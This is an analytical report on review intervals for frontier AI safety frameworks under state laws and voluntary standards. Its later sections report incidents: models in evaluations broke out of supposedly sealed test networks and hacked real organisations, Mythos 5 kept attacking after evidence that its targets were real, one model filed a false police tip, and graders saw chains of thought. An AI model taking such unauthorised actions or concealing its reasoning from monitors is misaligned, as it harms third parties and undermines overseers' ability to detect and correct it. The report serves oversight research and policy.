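California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since followed it closely. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* began as SB 315. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar, except that only Illinois requires an audit.

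The strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must review their published framework at least once a year. If they make a material modification, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. The laws also don't require a company to publish the review itself, so if the framework stays the same, an outsider can't tell whether the company reviewed it carefully or even reviewed it.

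The company must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. The company explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

Companies must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives officials some information about models that the public can't use. Read literally, though, the rule only requires companies to pass on assessments they have made, not to carry out a new one each quarter. Companies can also propose a different schedule, though New York has to agree to it, while in California they only have to notify the Office of Emergency Services.

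The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York originally set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the lowest in this group, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

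New York and Illinois don't list a missed yearly review as a punishable violation, but it could probably still count as one. Both states list failing to follow the company's framework, and that framework must explain how the company revisits it.

New York may tighten its rules without passing another law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad powers and will enforce the Act and write detailed regulations. The office in charge may consider adding reporting requirements.

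### Outside auditors

Some laws already require yearly outside audits of AI systems. New York City, for example, requires employers to have their AI hiring software audited for bias. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

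The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act, and anything else the audit reasonably needs. But the developer can require on-site reading and forbid note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, so officials may see no more of the report than the public does.

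The Illinois General Assembly defined this as a compliance audit. An auditor could find that staff cut the number of test runs below the framework's minimum. If the framework set no minimum, the auditor might record full compliance even when the test was too weak to find anything.

AB 1405, a California bill from 2025, provides for a state register in which AI auditors enrol before carrying out certain audits, and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. The register might keep out unqualified or compromised auditors. But the bill places duties on auditors, not developers, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

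The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for an outside auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that never appointed an auditor would break its commitment, but that alone would not be illegal.

### What a management standard checks

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI. It is a management-system standard, so it covers policies, responsibilities and records but doesn't set a pass mark for any model. Organisations adopt it voluntarily, and many pay an outside body to certify that they meet it.

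The standard requires the organisation to repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. The organisation must also carry out internal audits at planned intervals to check whether its practices meet its own rules and the standard's, and whether staff apply them effectively. Top managers then review the audit results, any changes in circumstances and whatever went wrong since their last review. The organisation chooses all these intervals. An outside certifier normally returns every year and repeats the full certification every third year.

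The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance and offers no certificate. It recommends that organisations plan periodic reviews, decide how often to hold them and involve experts who did not build the system. It also recommends regularly checking whether the metrics are still appropriate, which could reveal a measurement that has stopped working.

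An auditor can easily confirm that a review took place, but it is much harder to confirm that the review would have found a fault. Suppose a company plans to test its chatbot's refusals every year, but only in English. An ISO auditor would probably ask for the plan, the test records, the minutes of the managers' review and proof that someone fixed the problems. All of these could be in order even if the chatbot would explain how to make a bomb when asked in Portuguese. A good auditor might ask why the risk assessment left out other languages, since the standard calls for valid risk assessments.

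| Rule | Scheduled re-check | What triggers another | Who sees the result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Framework every 12 months; reports on top models every 6 | Anything that materially undermines the safety argument | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| California SB 53 | Framework yearly; internal-use summaries every 3 months | New or substantially modified model | Public; Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries | Yes |
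| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Public; Department of Financial Services gets the summaries | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | As in California | Public; emergency management agency gets the summaries | Yes; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Intervals the organisation chooses | Significant changes | Managers and any certifier | No |
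| NIST framework | Intervals the organisation chooses | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | No |

### Can an outsider enforce a review?

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the complaint to a framework that OpenAI published in May to meet the law. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model would get a tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier called for particular precautions.

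OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the accompanying reports gave a tier for any of the four dangers. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and the Midas Project objected that this framework contains no assessment for loss of control. The omission was awkward because OpenAI's own agents had broken out of a test environment that year.

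OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing, but it is less clear that OpenAI broke the law. It might have assigned them internally, or might argue that its other assessments served the same purpose. However, SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and such risks include a model evading its developer's control. In the reply that Nolan and Forlini report, OpenAI doesn't explain where readers could find that assessment.

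The Midas Project could publish its complaint but couldn't sue for the penalty, because SB 53 reserves that power for California's Attorney General. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits under their Acts. An outsider can therefore expose a missing review and press officials to act, but can't force the company to do the review.

This violation was also unusually easy to look for, because both the promise and the reports were public. The Midas Project couldn't have found a missing internal-use summary the same way. New York and Illinois exempt those summaries from public-records requests, so an outsider would probably need help from an employee. The California and Illinois laws protect certain safety staff who report violations, but New York's Act does not.

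Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said of companies' frameworks that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that promised less would have given him less to compare, so companies have a reason to write vague frameworks. They can also loosen an existing framework if they publish and justify the change. Publication makes the kind of drift Vaughan described easier to see, but a reader still has to compare the versions and object.

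### SB 53 after its first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should put the law into practice. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and government bodies check the companies' claims. A year after the law passed, the report still treats some basic matters as choices for California to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

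They call the law a critical first step but think California needs more capacity for outside evaluation and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. This suggests that the state relies more on trust than on outside checks. The group knows the subject from both government and industry. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

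According to Fisher Phillips, by 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly anonymised reports on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports. These will give the public a little more information, but they will not show how carefully companies reviewed their frameworks.

The laws also rest on assumptions that can become outdated. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a "frontier model" every year from 2027. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they warned that the Act's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, whereas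 the Code sets a six-month interval for reports on the most capable models.

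## How often should one check, and how closely?

A company can find faults sooner by reviewing more often or by making each review more likely to catch them. Policies and laws mostly set the frequency, such as every three to six months for Anthropic or every six months under the EU Code, because it is easy to check whether a company met a deadline. They rarely specify how likely a review should be to find a fault, which can matter just as much.

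### The average delay

Suppose a company holds a review every *T* months, a fault begins at a random moment between two reviews, and each review finds it with probability *p*. The first review comes on average *T*/2 months after the fault begins. The company needs 1/*p* reviews on average to find the fault, just as a player needs six throws on average to roll a six. Each review after the first adds *T* months, so:

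mean delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

If reviews happen every six months and each has an even chance of finding the fault (*p* = 0.5), the mean delay is 9 months. Halving the interval cuts it to 4.5 months. Keeping the six-month interval and raising *p* to 0.9 cuts it to about 3.7 months, so the more thorough review finds faults sooner on average, even though it happens half as often. Some delays are still very long. With six-month reviews and *p* = 0.5, one fault in eight gets past three reviews in a row and so lasts at least a year.

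The formula helps assess Anthropic's decision in 2024 to lengthen its review interval from three months to six so that its testers could be more thorough. If a quarterly review had found half of the faults present, a six-monthly one would have to find 80% to keep the mean delay the same. If the quarterly review had found only 30%, then 52% would be enough. If it had found more than two-thirds, even a perfect six-monthly review would find faults later on average, so the longer interval makes sense only if the quarterly reviews were missing many faults.

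The formula also leaves out what happens after someone finds the fault. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes an audit of the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, two years before the plant released a cloud of toxic gas in 1984. The audit recorded most of the practices that led directly to the disaster, including leaking valves and bad pressure gauges, but nobody made sure that the plant fixed them.

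### Reviews with the same blind spot

The formula treats each review as an independent chance to catch drift, like another throw of a die, so it doesn't hold if every review has the same blind spot.

Two hypothetical companies each find half of their chatbots' faults at the first review. At the first company, each review has a 50% chance of finding each remaining fault, so after four reviews the testers have found 94% of them. The second company tests only in English, and half of its chatbot's faults show up only in Portuguese. Its first review finds every fault that shows up in English, but repeating the review will never find the others. The second company would also have the cleaner record, because its later reviews would find nothing.

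Engineers make a similar mistake when they count on backup equipment. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had redundant ways to stop a blowout, but Leveson points out that one cause could disable them all. Space shuttle engineers at first assumed that the seals in the booster joints would fail independently. Tests disproved this years before the Challenger accident, but nobody updated the database at the NASA centre where managers made the launch decision.

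A company that wants its reviews to add up therefore has to vary them, by changing the testers, the languages or the method.

### How many cases to read

Reviewers seldom read every case, so *p* often depends on how many they sample. If a share *f* of all cases contain a fault, the chance that *n* random cases are all clean is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

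Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* applies this kind of reasoning to an error that exposed about 8% of a model's chains of thought to the system that scored the model in training. Redwood thinks a reviewer who read 100 random samples would probably have caught it. By the formula, there is a more than 99.9% chance that those samples would have included an affected one. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so a reviewer who read 100 would have had at most about a 1% chance of seeing an affected one.

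In another real case, six test runs out of 141,006 went wrong. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need about 55,000 runs, or two-fifths of the total. (The formula above gives about 70,000 because it allows for drawing the same run twice, which matters mainly when the sample is a large share of the total.) For a fault that rare, having a program search every run is probably easier.

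A sample with no faults in it doesn't rule out rare ones. If a reviewer reads 100 cases and finds nothing wrong, they can rule out, at the 95% level, only faults that affect more than about 3% of cases. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases read.

Suppose a fault affects 0.01% of cases and a company reads 100 random cases every six months. Then *p* is about 1%, and combining the two formulas gives a mean delay of 50 years. Reading 100 cases every month would cut this to a little over eight years. Reading 10,000 every six months would cut it to about six and a half months, and spreading those 10,000 over six monthly reviews would cut it to about six months. So the delay for rare faults depends heavily on the total amount of reading and hardly at all on the timetable, whereas the timetable determines almost all of the delay for faults that any competent review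 would find.

All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises a faulty case on seeing it. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance of catching the 8% error in 100 samples falls from near certainty to about 55%. If nobody has told them what to look for, they may recognise none, in which case a bigger sample won't help. Redwood Research noted that its own estimate holds only if the reviewer knew that the scoring system was not supposed to see the chains of thought.

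Redwood also proposed an automated check that doesn't depend on a reader's attention. A program takes random training runs, alters only the chain of thought, and scores each run again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the scoring system has probably been using the chain of thought. Redwood also suggested that auditors look more closely at the end of training, where a few bad cases may have more influence.

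### The interval and the speed of change

So far the only thing that changes between reviews is the fault, but the models themselves are also improving. If the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8 times in six months and 8 times in twelve. The growth between two reviews depends heavily on that doubling time:

| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
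|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI's estimate for cyber tasks, February 2026) | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 8 months (AISI's estimate for cyber tasks, November 2025) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

Nobody knows the rate precisely, as the gap between AISI's two estimates shows. A rate for cyber tasks may also not apply to biology or sabotage, and a model that can complete a task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. But if a company chose yearly reviews because it believed the doubling time was eight months, and it turned out to be four, the company would need to review every six months to allow the same growth between reviews.

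A company can use the same arithmetic to decide how long a test result should count. Suppose a dangerous task takes a human expert 20 hours, and the model can complete tasks of up to 5 hours. The model would need two doublings to reach 20 hours, which would take sixteen months at the slow rate and eight at the fast one. Since attackers can keep trying, a careful developer would set the result to expire well before eight months.

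Other assumptions don't depend on this trend. If an engineer connects a test machine to the internet by mistake, the assumption that it is isolated becomes false immediately, however slowly models improve. A single interval between checks will therefore be too long for some assumptions and needlessly short for others.

### Dates, triggers and alarms

The best argument for a fixed date is that it makes people check even when nothing seems wrong. An event triggers a review only if someone notices it and judges it important, and a stronger checkpoint under an old name is easy to miss. People also tend to put off thinking about things that are stressful or conflict with their other goals, which Leveson describes as "defensive avoidance". An engineer who suspects a week before a launch that a safeguard has weakened has both reasons to avoid thinking about it. If the review is already scheduled,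 nobody has to ask for it.

The drawback of scheduled reviews is that a fault can begin the day after one review and go unnoticed until the next. Triggered reviews happen sooner, and they focus effort where it is most likely to find faults, since accidents often follow some kind of change. If a company gives its chatbot a new tool, it makes little sense to wait until the end of the quarter to test it.

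Google DeepMind promises to update its safety framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. It also says it may update the safety cases for individual models if monitoring after release makes this necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends the monitoring but asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. The request is reasonable, because without a stated threshold, a manager who doesn't want to reopen a decision can conclude that the evidence isn't strong enough.

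Continuous monitoring is faster still. Suppose automatic alarms catch 70% of a company's possible faults within a day, and reviews catch the other 30% after an average of nine months. The mean delay falls from nine months to about 2.7. But the remaining faults are the ones nobody thought to measure, and reviewers may overlook them for the same reason, so nine months is probably optimistic for those.

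Alarms can drift too. When the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool at the Bhopal plant was turned off, the threshold of the high-temperature alarm was raised to match, and the plant lost its early warning. Measuring more things is not enough either. According to Leveson, the shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics every month before it lost Columbia in 2003, but none helped to predict the accident.

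A company probably needs all three kinds of check, but they shouldn't duplicate one another. A scheduled review that only goes over last quarter's alarm data adds little. It is more useful for asking what the alarms can't detect and whether anyone has moved a threshold.

### Tying a check to each assumption

Planners at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this in the years around the end of the Cold War. They were helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead, and forecasts based on current trends had become unreliable. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, start from the existing plan and work through five steps:

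1. List the assumptions that would force a significant change of plan if they were false.
2. Identify which of them could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers, and how.
3. Define "signposts", which are events or thresholds that clearly show that an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Choose "shaping actions", which try to keep the assumption true (or, occasionally, to make it fail).
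5. Choose "hedging actions", which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

Finding the assumptions is the hard part, since organisations rarely write them all down. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that leaders hadn't anticipated or had forgotten they were making. To find out what might change, planners asked 16 experts to imagine that they had heard no news for 30 years and had to judge whether the Army's plans still suited the world. Each expert could first ask ten yes-or-no questions, which showed what changes they thought possible. An AI company could try something similar by asking its staff what they would want to know before re-approving a model after a year away.

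Planning at the oil company Shell provides a good example of a signpost. The company was considering an expensive platform in the Troll gas field, which would make sense only if gas prices did not fall. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet gas and oil to 35% of the market, and that agreement depended on bad relations with Moscow. Shell's planners therefore listed the people who might lead a Soviet reform, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and a little-known economist. In 1985 Gorbachev brought that economist to Moscow as his chief adviser.

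Few signposts are so clear. Participants at an Army workshop tried and failed to name one event that would show the Army was turning away from its international role. Dewar and colleagues also prefer signposts that an opponent would find hard to fake, which matters when an AI model can recognise a test. They concede that nothing could prove in the short term that their method works, and their main evidence is that planners found it useful.

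Leveson adapted the method to engineering. Her "leading indicators" are warning signs that a safety assumption has failed or is dangerously weak. They are meant to catch assumptions that were wrong from the start as well as those that became wrong later. For each indicator, the organisation writes down the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it is false. Leveson wants people to agree on the action in advance because they are more likely to deny a problem once it has appeared. She also suggests that an independent group may need to do the checking, since project managers are under pressure to deliver.

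After the Columbia accident, NASA gave an independent body the power to approve technical decisions. Leveson proposed tracking how long approvals took, because engineers might start working around the body if it became too slow. An AI developer could track how long its safety team takes to sign off on updates, and might notice practical drift before anyone had broken a rule.

The two methods differ on which assumptions to drop when the list gets too long. RAND's planners would reluctantly drop those with the lowest risk, meaning importance multiplied by the probability of failure. Leveson distrusts such probabilities. Boeing expected one battery failure per 10 million flight hours on its 787, but two occurred in the first 52,000. She asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life. Her approach seems safer for AI, where there is little history from which to estimate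 probabilities, but it produces longer lists.

Those lists can still be manageable. At a drinking-water plant, researchers used a related method to identify 43 warning signs, only six of which the staff had been using. The plant added 14 to its safety system. This shows that the method finds signs that experienced staff consider worth watching, but not that it prevents accidents.

### Indicators that can contradict a safety case

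UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires companies to keep testing their safety cases against data from real use. They do this with safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021) write in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* that an indicator must have a measured quantity, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. An engineer can't tell whether a car is safe just from knowing that its camera misses 1% of pedestrians. The miss rate becomes an indicator when the safety case claims that the car is safe because the camera misses no more than, say, 2%. If the measured rate rises above 2%, the claim is false and someone has to revise the argument.

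Indicators are especially useful where a backup hides a fault. Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, imagines a car with two computers, one of which crashes every ten minutes although the safety calculation assumed one crash a year. The passengers might not notice all day, because the other computer takes over, but sooner or later both will fail at once. Similarly, an AI developer that runs two filters in sequence could count how often the second catches something the first let through. If the number rises, the first filter is probably getting worse or facing harder attacks, even though no user has yet received a dangerous answer.

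Koopman also recommends counting surprises, or situations the designers hadn't considered. If testers still meet one every hour, customers will too. This partly answers the objection that monitoring covers only what someone thought to measure, but a low count is reassuring only if people are looking for surprises and don't dismiss the harmless ones.

An indicator can prove a safety claim false, but a claim can also fail while its indicator still looks fine. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) stress this limit in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, and add that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator. They propose further indicators that check the first set. For example, if an accident happens and no indicator in the first set gave a warning, that set is inadequate. They call this initial work, and the paper presents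 the design without testing it.

A *dynamic safety case* applies the same idea to the whole safety argument. The developer links claims to live measurements. When a measurement crosses its threshold, software marks the linked claim, and every conclusion that rests on it, as in doubt. Staff then have to repair the argument, or restrict or withdraw the system.

The measurements could also change how confident the developer is in a claim. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and gives the remaining 10% to a rate of one in 100. It sends the filter 500 dangerous test requests. If the filter misses none, the developer's confidence should rise above 99%, by Bayes' theorem. If it misses four, confidence should fall to about 7%.

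For frontier AI, such updating is still mostly a proposal. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves it to future work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves out monitoring and review to keep the survey manageable.

### One entry in an assumption register

A company doesn't need special software to start. It can keep a register, which is a list of its safety assumptions with a check attached to each. An entry for the chatbot that might stop refusing in Portuguese could look like this:

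| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The chatbot gives bomb-making instructions in reply to fewer than 1% of requests in Portuguese |
| Claim it supports | The public can safely use the chatbot |
| Owner | Head of safeguard testing |
| Test | 300 new requests in Portuguese every month; any harmful answer counts as a failure |
| Check on the test | The same requests, sent to a copy with its safeguards off, must produce harmful answers |
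| Alarm | Refusals per hour in Portuguese fall by half |
| Trigger | A model update, a changed filter or a newly published way around the safeguards |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
| Action if false | Restore the last version that passed; revisit decisions made since then |

The number 300 comes from the sampling formula. If the chatbot gave harmful answers 1% of the time, a test of 300 requests would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one, and with monthly tests the mean delay before detection would be about 17 days. But the threshold is so strict that a chatbot that gave harmful answers to only 1 in 1,000 requests would satisfy the assumption and still fail the test in about one month out of four. The owner would then need a larger follow-up test before restoring the old version.

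An expiry date is stricter than a review date. If a team misses a review, the old approval normally stays in force. When an assumption expires, the company can no longer rely on it until the owner has checked it again, so someone will notice a missed check. But if every assumption expired on the same day, people would be tempted to renew them all without looking, so it is better to stagger the dates.

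The register can't contain assumptions that nobody has noticed, so Leveson recommends going back to the register periodically and after every serious incident. If the failed assumption was on the register, the company should find out whether anyone checked it and what they did with the result. If it was missing, the company should ask why, because the same reason may have kept other assumptions off the register.

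## What have re-checks at AI companies found, and what set them off?

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began searching old test records for signs that its models had reached the internet from networks that were supposed to be sealed. It found that they had, and that they had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic started the search because a competitor had reported a similar problem two days earlier.

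### A sealed network that was open

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains. Testers give a model a fictional scenario and tell it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine. The model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic ran these exercises without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. That was safe only if the network was closed. The models were told in their instructions that it was, but Anthropic and its testing partner, the company Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew that the machines had live internet access.

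A different model caused each incident:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a made-up company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional firm's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further in.
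- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the assumption had been false for about three months or more. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic started its own search two days later and stopped all cyber tests the same day. It had identified all three incidents by the end of the next day, so almost all of the detection delay came before the search began.

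The two victims that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed either. PyPI's automated security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but this didn't lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

Anthropic regularly runs tests like these before it releases a model, but nobody routinely checked the tests themselves. Anthropic concedes that it could have found the problem sooner by validating every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs live or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. In his commentary on the August risk report, thezvi objected that Anthropic counts its automated monitoring of transcripts as a reason to think it would notice a badly misbehaving model. He pointed out that Anthropic had not noticed these break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and asked why anyone should trust it to notice the next problem. The objection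 weakens Anthropic's argument, although monitoring for one kind of misbehaviour could still work even if nobody watches for another.

### The fourth incident

The July review missed a fourth break-in, which Anthropic disclosed in September in a longer assessment of the models' behavior. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task. Anthropic didn't know about the incident when it released the finished model and published its first risk report in February.

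The July review covered 141,006 test runs, all those in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. To find them quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search its records, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the first three incidents. Anthropic scanned the missed runs and found the fourth incident, a break-in that had happened about seven months earlier.

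The search missed the January run because Anthropic had not included it in the 141,006 transcripts it chose to examine, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. An outside investigation exposed the gap before the investigators had read anything, because it required Anthropic to assemble a complete set of records.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before, including transcripts from training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

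That is fairly reassuring. However, Anthropic also tested whether a newer monitor, which reads models' chains of thought, would have caught the original incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Claude could make the same mistake when it scans Claude's transcripts.

Less serious cases were still emerging in the autumn. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic found the message on 28 September, 72 days later. The police department's software had flagged it as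 spam, but the department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The false tip already existed when Anthropic began its July search, but that search covered only cyber tests. In other tests unrelated to hacking, models ran commands on a university server through a software flaw and used access tokens to reach public data that normally costs money. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* traces these discoveries to the same round of transcript reviews that followed OpenAI's admission in July. The breach at Hugging Face thus led Anthropic to look for hacking, and its reviews eventually exposed other behaviour it had not set out to find.

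METR also scanned its own tests, and reported at the end of August in *Update on Security at METR* (2026) that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Organisations rarely publish results like this, so it's hard to know how often such searches find nothing.

### A quick explanation that didn't last

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. This explanation relied on what the models had written in their chains of thought.

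In Anthropic's September assessment, researchers restarted each model from points partway through the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

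In July, Anthropic cited the fact that the research model had stopped attacking as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers later reran the model from earlier points, it kept attacking on most attempts, so its stopping may have been luck.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. It says the claims it made in July about what Claude believed, when it was in a hurry to disclose the incidents, were too strong. The triggered review was good at finding the break-ins, which leave searchable traces, but much worse at explaining them.

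The correction mattered because it undermined a second safety assumption. If the only fault was an open network, Anthropic could fix it by closing the network. If the models were reckless, its pre-release tests should have shown that, and they gave no warning that the problem was this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. It has now built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while two newer models behaved this way about 30% of the time. (Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation, since the models said they were in a simulation and this time they were right.)

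### Training that graded the chain of thought

Developers read a model's chain of thought to find out whether it intends to misbehave. Many therefore try to keep the chain of thought away from the *grader*, the software that scores the model's work during training. Suppose a model writes "I'll fake the result" and then fakes it. If the grader lowers the score because of that sentence, the model might learn to stop faking results, or it might learn only to stop writing the sentence. A developer reading the transcripts afterwards would have trouble telling which had happened.

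Anthropic assumed that graders did not see the chain of thought, but they did in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a training task). The error affected Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, lasting through the training of two models that Anthropic went on to release and into the training of the third. According to a statement from Anthropic, quoted in a comment under Redwood Research's post on the error, it was limited to tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

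Anthropic had already found the smaller error in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and reported it when it released the model. That error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. The release review missed the larger error, which affected about one sample in 12 in the same model. Staff can't have found the smaller error through a systematic search for errors of that kind.

They identified the larger one while developing Mythos Preview. In its risk update for that model, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think the errors posed a significant danger in a model of that ability, but wrote that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

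Redwood was harsher, estimating that someone could have noticed the fault in a few hours of work when it first occurred, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a process that caught most such errors before training. It suggested, explicitly as speculation, that the fault arose because many teams were building training tasks separately and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Redwood also cautioned against generalising too far, because Anthropic put little weight on the chain of thought in its risk reports and its staff had probably taken more care over the parts of the safety plan that they did rely on.

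Even so, the problem returned. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, Anthropic estimated in its August report that graders had seen the chain of thought in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said new controls were meant to bring this below 0.1%.

OpenAI made the same mistake but found it by building a system that automatically detects whether a grader can see the chain of thought, then running it over past training runs. The system found the mistake in the training of several recent models that OpenAI had already released. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI investigated the consequences and showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

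OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight, mainly because seeing the chain of thought had not measurably changed the grader's scores, and because a measure of how easily people could monitor the model had stayed roughly level over the affected training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training without the fault and got the same monitoring score.

Redwood mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of its extra worry from the news. As an example of what the tests could have missed, it described a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and a grader that penalizes the model only in those cases. The affected episodes were 1.5% of the total, so this would happen in about 15 episodes in a million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) OpenAI's measurements could not detect an effect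 that small, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn not to mention the wish. Redwood put the probability of something like this at about 3%.

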